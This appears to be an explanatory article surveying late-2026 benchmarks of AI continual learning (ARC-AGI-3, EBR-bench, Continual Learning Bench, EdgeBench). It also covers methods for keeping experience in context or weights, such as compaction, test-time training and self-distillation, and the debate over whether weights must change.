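Astra, run at maximum effort with its reasoning state preserved, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even on games they could solve. It now describes a more binary pattern, in which a model that understands a game's mechanics plays about as efficiently as a person.

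The comparison favors Astra somewhat, because the human testers had no scratch pad. They also cost far less, at about $13 per game attempted plus $5 for each game completed. Astra's best run cost roughly $340 per game, assuming it played each of the 55 games once.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. It is also unclear which ability the score reflects most. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance.

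Training may also account for part of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that models had absorbed material from the foundation's two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colours for the numbers in a puzzle although the prompt never mentioned colours. A developer could likewise train a model on thousands of invented games. The model would still have to work out each new game by making moves, but it would already have learned ways of exploring.

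Later models score close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. These scores are probably with reasoning preserved, since GPT-6's listed score of 99.95% is close to its best result with the Provider Adapter.

Smaller models are far behind on ARC-AGI-3, even when they do well on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, which supplies a few worked examples of a hidden rule. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 2.55%. A model can thus be good at inferring a rule from examples chosen for it and still fail to discover rules by experimenting, although differences in harness may contribute to the gap.

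### EBR-bench: the same board game again and again

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people a few minutes. Epoch AI's EBR-bench uses the opening segment of the board game Earthborne Rangers, which takes an experienced player two to four hours and can take dozens of playthroughs to master. The player explores a wilderness with a deck of cards. Creatures and obstacles cause fatigue, which removes cards from the deck, and an in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The score is the number of objectives reached, out of 21. Epoch AI chose the game because it is mostly text and too obscure for models to have memorised.

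#### The flat curves of July 2026

Epoch AI ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through 30 playthroughs of a game. Each model received the rulebook, a card database and a map, and could keep notes. It was told that only the last 20% of its playthroughs would count, so it could experiment in the others. Scores stayed roughly flat across the playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives. Scores had improved somewhat over the previous year, but only because newer models started higher.

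The models made the same tactical mistakes throughout. An expert accumulates about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, which leaves time for about 15 rounds a day. A random player accumulates 3.5 points per round, which leaves time for about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 averaged 2.1 points, or fewer than 8 rounds a day, because they pursued objectives without first dealing with nearby threats.

They also explored too little. Players can choose among 32 broad types of deck, and the strongest decks may allow twice the score of the weakest. Yet each model used a single type for at least half of its practice playthroughs, and Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so the models also had trouble following good advice. A more detailed guide later had a larger effect.

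These results came from one to three runs per model, and Epoch AI's figure for human performance rested on a single expert's recollection.

#### The audit and the learning score

Epoch AI commissioned Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review EBR-bench. The auditors considered the game well suited to testing models but criticised the benchmark as a measure of continual learning. Agents left contradictions in their notes and often recorded anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors recommended making agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before compaction and giving them many more playthroughs. They also wanted experiments to isolate the effect of notes and compaction.

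Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* explains which suggestions the group adopted. It declined to force note-taking or give warnings, because it wants to measure whether models manage their own notes and cope with compaction. It tried 18 playthroughs but dropped them because they added little for their cost. It did adopt a version of the proposed experiment, in which a model that gets ten playthroughs competes with a copy that gets only two:

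$$\text{learning score} = \max(S_9, S_{10}) - \max(S'_1, S'_2)$$

Here $S_9$ and $S_{10}$ are the scores of the last two of ten playthroughs, and $S'_1$ and $S'_2$ come from a separate run in which the model is told it has only two playthroughs and must do its best from the start. A model that is already good at the game does well in both runs, so its learning score is near zero.

At the time of the audit, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from the extra playthroughs in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3. These gains are modest compared with the maximum of 21, and Epoch AI agrees that its setup probably doesn't show the most models could learn. The score also doesn't count anything a model learns within the two-playthrough run.

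#### People and the banned card

Between mid-July and mid-August 2026, Epoch AI paid 15 people to play under conditions close to the models'. They could spend up to 60 hours and earned a bonus for reaching at least 10 objectives and a larger one for 15. Two dropped out. The best player reached all 21.

Epoch AI also measured how much these people improved, but it had to compare their first two playthroughs with their last two, because people can't forget the game and start again. The participants knew that their first attempts wouldn't count, so the comparison may overstate their improvement, although the transcripts showed them trying earnestly from the start.

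GPT-6 Astra was the first model whose average score was higher than the median human's. It got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's staff page *Benjamin Ou*, which summarises the researcher's reports. The card lets a player skip much of the fatigue management and travel planning. The best human participant had also used it, and earlier models had played it without using its full potential.

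Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model finds one trick. The ban did not significantly change the scores of several other leading models. Finding the trick may have been a result of experimenting, but one large discovery is weak evidence that a model gets steadily better at a complicated task.

### Continual Learning Bench: a long series of related problems

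*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems improve at work closer to an office job. The benchmark, which is separate from the similarly named CL-bench, has six sequences of 12 to 120 problems each, covering database queries, software repair, sales forecasts, poker, medical studies and monitoring radio signals. The problems within a sequence share a hidden structure that a system can discover only by working through them.

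In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The table and column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more if it makes fewer. An agent that works out the price rule on question 3 does not have to investigate it again on question 10. Halfway through, tables are renamed and columns are reformatted, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

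To separate learning from skill, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its history and once with a fresh start on every problem. Let $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ be its average rewards in the two runs and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average. The normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

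If a system scores 0.4 without its history and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, its gain is 0.15 of a possible 0.6, or 25%. The best system's gain was about 25%.

| What the system kept | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history in its context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| One long session in Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
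| Facts that the software Mem0 extracts and retrieves | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| The whole history in its context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| The whole history in its context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| A "playbook" updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |

Every system in the table improved with experience, and keeping the full history did at least as well as more elaborate forms of memory. The margins of error overlap for most of the systems, though, so their exact ranking means little.

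The results behind the average also differ widely between sequences. The leading system improved clearly on the sales and radio tasks, but barely on medical studies, software repair and poker. In the radio task, a system has to report which channels are in use, including those of transmitters that are currently silent. Much of the gain comes from remembering which transmitters appeared in earlier scans, which is closer to record-keeping than to working out a rule. In the medical studies, misleading correlations obscure the hidden structure, and none of the systems found it. Systems also commonly held on to wrong early beliefs after feedback had contradicted them.

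The results are already dated, since none of the 12 systems on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, uses a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026. There is also no human baseline yet, so nobody knows how much of the remaining 75% a person could achieve.

### EdgeBench: twelve hours on one task

EdgeBench contains 134 tasks on which an agent can work for at least 12 hours. Human experts took an average of 57 hours per task. The tasks include large changes to production software, machine-checked proofs, optimisation problems, financial and legal documents, and full-length games. For feedback, an agent can run its own tests without limit and submit its work to a judge that scores it on hidden cases. The benchmark also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the results.

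The ByteDance team ran five models three times on each task and averaged the best score each had reached so far.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 |

All five kept improving, but they had already reached at least 69% of their final score after two hours. The averages closely follow a curve that the team calls log-sigmoid:

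$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to reach half of that ceiling, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. With illustrative values of 60 for the ceiling, one hour for the midpoint and 0.6 for $\beta$, the formula gives 36.1 after two hours, 41.8 after four and 49.0 after twelve. GPT-5.5 scored 36.8, 42.1 and 48.4 at those times. ByteDance's own fitted curves explain at least 99.7% of the variation for every model. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the rest of the run to within one point on average.

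ByteDance suggests that progress takes this shape because each part of a task that an agent completes makes neighbouring parts easier to reach. Progress would then be slow at first, when little is done, and slow again at the end, when little remains. ByteDance also suggests that progress follows the logarithm of time because a task that needs ten times as long tends to open up many more possible paths.

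The explanation is plausible, but the fit gives it little support because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. Individual tasks showed long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the smooth curve appeared only in the average over many tasks.

#### Learning or search?

A best-so-far score can never fall, so it would rise with more attempts even if the agent learned nothing. If each attempt at a task independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%, after six attempts and 72% after twelve. Averaged over many tasks, luck alone can produce a smooth curve.

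The ByteDance team therefore compared two ways for Opus 4.8 to spend 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. In one, the agent worked continuously. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, carried nothing over between them, and was scored on the best result. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so accumulated experience added 6.9 points beyond what repeated attempts produced.

Part of that advantage may not be learning in the usual sense. The continuous agent also kept its files, and a half-finished program is useful even to an agent that doesn't remember writing it. A second comparison better isolates the effect of context. *EdgeBench* ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context of either 200,000 or one million tokens and the same access to files. With the larger context, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. So some of what an agent learns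 is not saved in its files.

One run combined search with learning. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves from the raw detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but the failures changed what it tried next. Early feedback showed that its estimates of how the two merging objects moved were weak, and in the fifth hour it concentrated on the assumed masses. In 17 submissions, the score for the motion estimates rose from 64.2 to 89.0. The overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the run. An agent that ignored the feedback could have made as many submissions but would have had no reason to concentrate on the weakest part.

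#### The claim that learning speed doubles

*EdgeBench* also reports that the speed of learning doubles about every three months. The team selected 18 tasks on which different models' first attempts all scored about 7 out of 100, and measured how many points each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best result, though newer models did not always submit more often.

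The trend is real on these tasks, but "learning speed" may not be the right name for it. Two models with the same low starting score can differ in how well they write or debug code, and the better programmer will gain more in two hours without being a better learner. The tasks also make up only a seventh of the benchmark, and because the maximum score is 100, gains can't keep doubling. A 20-point gain in two hours could double only twice. The restart comparison would be a better basis for such a trend, but the team ran it for only one model.

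### Does the gain carry over to a new task?

Neither EdgeBench nor the Earthborne Rangers benchmark measures whether experience helps with a different task. EdgeBench's tasks are independent, and a model that practises Earthborne Rangers is tested on the same game. ARC-AGI-3 measures whether experience transfers within a game, because later levels combine earlier mechanics in new ways, but not between games, because each one starts afresh.

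Continual Learning Bench measures this most directly. Its problem sequences change partway through, for example when the database gets new table names. Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when only older experience can help. Plasticity is the gain on later problems, after the system has had feedback on the new conditions.

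GPT-5.4 with its full history and the playbook system ACE showed almost no stability. Nearly all of their improvement came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, and they lost useful information when conditions changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes was the most stable, but it adapted less well to new information. Writing notes may force a model to state what it has learned in general terms. If an agent notes that "prices may be stored in different units, so check", the note remains useful even after the column names change.

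Evidence from games points the same way, but it is weak. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that won 3 of 10 runs of this card game without stored memories and 6 of 10 with a library of tactical rules. Ten runs are too few to rule out luck, and the library worked equally well when people wrote the rules, so the gain may not come from the agent's own experience. The agent reached difficulty levels 6 to 8 with memories that it updated between runs, compared with levels 2 to 4 without them.

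In an MIT experiment, 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 explored a simulated island for 30 hours without a goal. They then generally did better on new tasks there than identical agents that had not explored, according to UA.News' *AI agents performed tasks better after free exploration*. Six of them had discovered, for example, that a block flies farther if released while jumping. This is evidence of transfer to new goals within the same world.

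### Why the tests seemed to disagree

The four benchmarks differ in how much experience they provide, how much of it a model can keep and what they count as success.

| Benchmark | Experience in one run | What the model can keep | What the main score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | One game, usually minutes for a person | Moves and notes, or its reasoning state too | Actions needed compared with people |
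| EBR-bench | Ten playthroughs of 2 to 4 hours each for a person | Notes and compaction summaries | Objectives reached in the last two playthroughs |
| Continual Learning Bench | 12 to 120 related problems | Full history, notes or retrieved memories | Reward, with the gain over a fresh start reported beside it |
| EdgeBench | 12 hours or more on one task | Context, notes and all its work | Best result so far |

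What a model keeps explains the conflicting July reports better than run length does, because EBR-bench and EdgeBench both involve long runs. On EBR-bench, models compact their context several times in every playthrough, so the details of earlier games survive only if a model wrote them down. Each new playthrough starts the game from scratch, and the model has to use its notes to make better decisions on every turn. EdgeBench scores a piece of work that stays in place, so an agent that fixes a bug in the third hour benefits from the fix for the remaining nine hours, even if it forgets making it.

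The two benchmarks also differ in the feedback they provide. An EdgeBench agent can submit a draft and learn how good it is, often with some indication of what is wrong. An EBR-bench agent has to discover for itself which achievements count as objectives, and it may play for hours before it sees the consequences of a poor deck.

The headline scores also mix the skill a model starts with and the improvement it makes during the test. A model with a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 works out small games very quickly, partly because of abilities from training. A learning score on EBR-bench excludes those abilities because they raise the results of both runs. Claude Opus 5.5 could therefore be a strong player and still gain only 5 objectives from eight more playthroughs.

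Much of the remaining disagreement between benchmarks disappears when the same model is compared. GPT-5.5 did poorly on both game benchmarks, scoring about 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness and showing no improvement on EBR-bench. EdgeBench gave a different result, and it was the only one of the three that carried over the model's finished work as well as its notes. By the autumn, newer models had improved on both game benchmarks. Top scores on ARC-AGI-3 were close to the maximum, while most frontier models still gained only 2 or 3 objectives from practice at Earthborne Rangers.

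## Is learning in context enough, or must the weights change too?

A model with fixed weights can keep what it learns only in its context, or in files that it later reads back into its context. The context ends with the session, holds a limited number of tokens, and uses memory for every token. Researchers disagree about whether developers can work around these limits or whether a model must eventually store its experience in its weights.

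### What a long context costs

For each token, every attention layer computes a key and a value, and it needs them again whenever a later token looks back. The software therefore keeps them in memory, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Suppose a model has $L$ layers, each layer stores $H$ keys and $H$ values per token (its "key-value heads"), each key or value is a list of $d$ numbers, and each number takes $b$ bytes. The cache then needs

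$$2 \times L \times H \times d \times b$$

bytes per token, where the 2 covers the key and the value. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number, this comes to 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A context of one million tokens takes 328 GB, more than four of Nvidia's H100 chips can hold. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take only 140 GB at the same precision, and one copy of them can serve many users, while each long session needs its own cache.

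Developers can shrink the cache, for example by limiting most layers to recent tokens, but this may reduce accuracy. If one layer in six kept the full history, the example model would need about 55 GB for a million tokens instead of 328 GB. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) tested this design on small models with 3 billion weights. When they hid a pass key in 128,000 tokens of text, the model with the reduced history found it 21% of the time, compared with 99% for an ordinary transformer.

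Long contexts also take more computation. Attention compares each new token with all the stored ones, so reading a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, offers a way to estimate how much context a model might need. Employers often say that new staff take six months or more to become productive on balance, so a model might need six months of experience in its window, or about 1,000 hours of work. If a worker reads, hears and writes 10,000 tokens an hour (about 25 pages), the total is 10 million tokens. This is ten times the window of Claude Fable 5.1, and the example model would need 3.3 terabytes to cache it. The estimate covers only text, and Patel points out that video fills a window far faster. But much of what a worker reads in six months is of no use later, so a model might not need to keep all of it.

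### Stretching the context

#### Compaction

If a system summarised its context every 250,000 tokens, six months of work would take 40 compactions. Each new summary draws on the previous summary rather than the original text, so details can disappear at each compaction. If a detail had an independent 95% chance of surviving each compaction, it would have a 13% chance of surviving all 40.

Compacting early can still be better than waiting until the window is nearly full. Epoch AI ran five models on its board game benchmark, EBR-bench, compacting the context either at 250,000 tokens or at about 90% of the window, which was close to 900,000 tokens or more for these models.

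| Model | Effect of compacting at 250,000 tokens | In objectives, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 points | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 points | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 points | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 points | −2.5 |

Four of the five models did better with less history in context, though three of the gains were smaller than one objective. Only Claude Fable 5 made good use of the longer context. The size of a model's window is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the model can use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel that one possible reason is that a developer may train a model on shorter contexts than the ones it later handles for users.

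#### Notes and playbooks

A model can also write notes to a file. Unlike a summary, a file can outlast the session, and the model decides what goes into it. But on Continual Learning Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no more from experience when it used its own notes than when it used its full history.

Agentic context engineering (ACE) makes note-taking more systematic. After each attempt at a task, a model reviews what happened and adds, keeps or drops individual entries in a "playbook", which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. Editing individual entries helps because a model that rewrites the whole playbook each time tends to make it shorter and vaguer.

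*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested ACE on chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying the renamed label to a particular email. On three-step chains, ACE's playbook raised the success rate of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step chains, the success rate was close to zero with or without the playbook.

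#### Recursive language models

A recursive language model keeps a long text outside its context window, in a file or a program's memory. It searches the text with code, cuts it into pieces, sends each piece to another copy of the model with a question, and combines the answers, so no single copy has to hold everything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* lists recursive access as one way to adapt a model without changing its weights, but does not test it. Other software for working through long contexts gives a rough idea of the possible benefit. On CL-bench, the best such system solved nearly twice as many tasks as the most basic one with the same small model.

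Splitting a text works well when each piece contains part of the answer, but less well when the meaning of one piece depends on all the earlier ones. In Tollgate, the copies could find out whether the order of cards is reversed by each counting the sevens in their own piece and adding up the results. But if players could also swap hands, a copy that read only the middle of the game could not determine whose cards it was reading about.

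### Catastrophic forgetting

Storing experience in the weights would avoid the growing cache, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of earlier skills, because many skills depend on the same weights. Training on bridge adjusts each weight to reduce errors at bridge. The calculation doesn't include errors at Tollgate, so the change can ruin the model's play there.

Let $a_k$ be a model's accuracy on task $k$ just after training on it, and $z_k$ its accuracy on the same task after training on all $K$ tasks. A common measure of forgetting averages the change over every task but the last:

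$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{(z_1 - a_1) + (z_2 - a_2) + \dots + (z_{K-1} - a_{K-1})}{K-1}$$

Suppose a model reaches 80% at Tollgate, trains on bridge and reaches 75%, and then trains on chess. If it now scores 50% at Tollgate and 65% at bridge, it has lost 30 and 10 points, and its backward transfer, the average change, is −20. A positive value would mean that later training had improved the earlier skills.

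Researchers first saw this effect in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and the news site Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more. The safe remedy is to retrain on all the old data together with the new, which is slow and expensive. IBM sorts the cheaper remedies into three families:

- **Replay** mixes some earlier data, or text that imitates it, into the new training.
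- **Regularisation** restrains the weights that matter most to earlier tasks.
- **Dynamic architectures** add new capacity for each skill.

### Writing the context into the weights

#### Test-time training

Tandon and colleagues built a model that trains on its context as it reads. It works in blocks of 1,000 tokens.

1. The model predicts every token in the block from the tokens before it, using its current weights.
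2. The software measures the errors and takes one step of gradient descent, which changes the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers and leaves the attention weights alone.
3. The model reads the next block with the altered weights.

If $W_{i-1}$ are the adjustable weights before block $i$, $\ell_t$ is the error on token $t$, $b$ is the block size and $\eta$ the step size, the update is

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{block } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

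A text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 such steps. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so the cache stops growing and would stay at 2.6 GB in the example model from the cache calculation. The model retains older text only to the extent that it changed the weights. Each layer that changes also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

The starting weights need special preparation. Ordinary pretraining trains weights to predict well as they are. Tandon and colleagues instead trained them to predict well after the updates, by running the updates on each training text and adjusting the starting weights to reduce the resulting errors. In a toy version with no attention, updates barely helped when they began from ordinary weights, but worked almost as well as full attention when they began from prepared ones.

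In models with 3 billion weights, the method predicted text of up to 128,000 tokens slightly better than full attention, and at that length it read text 2.7 times as fast. But it found the hidden pass key only 6% of the time, about as often as a model with the same short attention window and no updates. The updates captured the gist of a text but lost the exact details, so the method is much better suited to reading a novel than a contract. Pretraining at the usual shorter lengths was also 3.4 times slower.

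Test-time training mainly makes long contexts cheaper. It does not make the learning last, since most versions reset the weights afterwards.

#### Nested Learning and Hope

Behrouz and colleagues observe that a transformer's attention responds to every token, while its MLPs, which store most of the knowledge from pretraining, never change after release. Their approach, Nested Learning, adds parts that change at intermediate speeds.

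The "continuum memory system" replaces the single MLP in each layer with a chain of MLP blocks, each updated on its own schedule. Suppose one block updates every 1,000 tokens, another every 10,000 and another every 100,000. After 25,000 tokens, the fast block has changed 25 times, the middle one twice and the slow one not at all. If new material overwrites a fact in the fast block, a slower block may still hold it. Training also links the blocks' starting values, so the fact can return to the fast block. The extra computation stays modest because only a few blocks change at any one time.

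Hope, the prototype, puts this chain after a small memory module that adapts as it processes text. The module also sets its own learning rate and controls how much it forgets. The team tested a Hope-based model on three text classification datasets, adding new categories in stages while requiring it to keep recognising the old ones. It was more accurate than the other continual learning methods and in-context learning. According to IBM, Hope also predicted text better than a standard transformer, but IBM AI architect Gabe Goodhart said the results reduce forgetting without resolving it.

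#### Self-distillation

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues at MIT and ETH Zurich use contextual learning to produce the training signal in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a teacher model. Here a single model plays both roles, with a worked example or a relevant article in its context when it is the teacher and only the question when it is the student.

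1. The student writes its own answer to the question.
2. For each token of that answer, the software compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to the possible next tokens.
3. Training shifts the student's weights towards the teacher's probabilities.
4. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's, and the process repeats.

If $x$ is the question and $c$ the extra material, the aim is to reduce the difference

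$$D = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, c)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi$ the teacher. Suppose that without the Tollgate page a model gives the queen a probability of 0.6 and the four of hearts 0.4, and that with the page it gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Then $D = 0.6 \ln 6 + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.9)$, or about 0.75. If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, $D$ falls to about 0.15, and the student now prefers the right card without the page. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with a version of the formula that swaps the two distributions.

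The student trains on answers in its own style, so its weights need to change less. By this kind of measure, ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples moved a model 1.26 nats away from its original behaviour, while the teacher was only 0.68 nats away. The teacher was also much better than the plain model on a test of calling software tools, where a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% with a worked example in its context.

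To test new knowledge, the team used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have seen in pretraining. Some questions were direct requests for facts, and others were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no article | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the text of the articles | 9% | 7% |
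| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation scored within two points of giving the model the right article each time, and the trained model could answer without any article. A model trained this way on tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn kept its earlier skills as it gained new ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill declined once training moved on to the next.

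The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and some forgetting remains. Its results depend on how well the model learns from context. At 3 billion weights, the model was such a weak teacher that ordinary fine-tuning did better. Self-distillation led by four points at 7 billion weights and by seven at 14 billion, which suggests that better contextual learning would improve weight updates too. The student sometimes copied the teacher's habits, starting answers with "Based on the text" when it had no text. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method for mathematics, in which the teacher has the correct answer to the problem.

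#### Editing weights directly

In November 2026 researchers showed that models can also change weights without training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In a separate experiment, an open model with 27 billion weights edited itself, and its score on unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

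Neither result amounts to learning on the job yet. Astra was repairing a known fault in the small model, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. The 27-billion-weight model started every session from its original weights, so its gains did not build up. Smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves.

#### No method wins everywhere

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight ways of adapting one small model, Qwen3-8B, including playbooks, test-time training, self-distillation and reinforcement learning. The ranking of the methods depended on what was changing.

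| What changes | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated task follows another | Self-distillation kept all three tasks at or above their starting level | Rewriting the prompt gained almost 40% on a finance task, then lost nearly all of it |
| Some Wikipedia facts change and others don't | Reinforcement learning improved on the new facts without harming the old ones | Self-distillation halved the score on facts that had not changed |
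| Weak stock market signals in company filings shift over the years | Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, where guessing gives 50% | Playbooks and reinforcement learning did worse on future years |

The result for Wikipedia facts is less damaging to self-distillation than it looks, because the study used a modified version. Its teacher was the model from the previous stage, which pulled the student back towards outdated beliefs, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' teacher has the new facts in its context. The comparison is more informative about prompt-based methods, which it used largely as designed. Rewritten prompts and playbooks adapted fastest, but they lost ground when the task changed because new instructions crowded out the old ones. A larger model might manage its instructions better.

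Weights are also poorly suited to storing exact details. Georgia Tech's Synapse method trains models on artificial news stories and questions about invented future events. Inc. Russia reports that it raised Gemma 3's accuracy to 79%, compared with 54% for a leading alternative, but that looking up exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, still worked better.

Personal weights are also inefficient to run, because chips work efficiently only when many users share the same weights. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to make full use of the hardware. A single user with a private copy of all the weights might use computing power more than 100 times less efficiently. Small add-on sets of weights, such as LoRA, avoid most of this inefficiency, but they suit minor adjustments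 better than large new skills.

### The dispute over continual learning

In June 2025 Patel argued on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that large companies were slow to adopt language models because the models lack basic abilities that human workers have, first among them continual learning. Transformer quotes him calling its absence a "huge huge problem" that he did not expect anyone to solve within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed on the podcast several months later.

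Other commentators think the problem will shrink without a special solution. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, wrote that scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In June 2026 Patel set out this position before criticising it.

**Can a context window hold enough experience?** Supporters of long contexts note that windows have grown about 500-fold since GPT-3, so another tenfold increase, enough to hold six months of one job, does not seem far-fetched. Patel replies that a cache can't keep growing as a model learns from more users, and that people learn by compressing what they experience instead, which helps them generalise. The arithmetic suggests that a window could hold one worker's experience, at a high price, but not the pooled experience of millions. Recent releases are weaker evidence of continued growth than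 the long trend, since Claude Fable 5.1's window holds one million tokens, half as many as Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold.

**Do models learn well enough within a session?** Patel estimates that language models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as people. Supporters of in-context learning answer that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. On their view, the important measure is how quickly a finished model learns within a session, and further reinforcement learning keeps improving that. Patel objects that such training needs tasks that a thousand copies of a model can attempt in parallel from the same starting point. Software repairs fit this description, but court cases, elections and new businesses don't.

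The disagreement is about whether skill at learning carries over from repeatable tasks to unrepeatable ones. Patel takes Amodei's remark about short and long contexts as a hint that the skill carries over only partly, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. The benchmark results are consistent with either answer. Models' near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 show that they can work out unfamiliar games, but they still improve only a little with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a longer and more complicated game.

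**Can notes carry a skill?** In August 2026 Patel compared a model that relies on notes to a line of students learning the saxophone. Each student plays once, writes advice for the next and leaves. No newcomer will play well at the first attempt, however good the advice becomes, because each player has to build up the skill themselves. A robotics result offers some support, since Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 did much better after brief fine-tuning than after one demonstration in its context.

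Much office knowledge, however, is easier to write down than breath control. A model reading a company's billing rules is like a trained saxophonist reading an unfamiliar score. In the disaster experiment, putting the right article in the context still beat every form of training. The saxophone argument is therefore persuasive for skills that people learn through long practice and can't easily describe, but weak for facts and explicit procedures. Patel claims that whole jobs need both kinds of knowledge.

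Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of a leading company's computing power goes to serving users, and that almost none of this work improves the model. Yet only real use reveals what organisations need and which mistakes a model tends to make. Where users allow it, a company can recover some of this experience by training its next model on past sessions. The experience then enters the weights in batches, months late and without the details of any one workplace.

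Patel (2025) also notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, and argues that this would make little sense if a system that learns like a person were close. This is weaker evidence than the rest, because a company might pay for such training to earn money now, whatever it expects in a few years.

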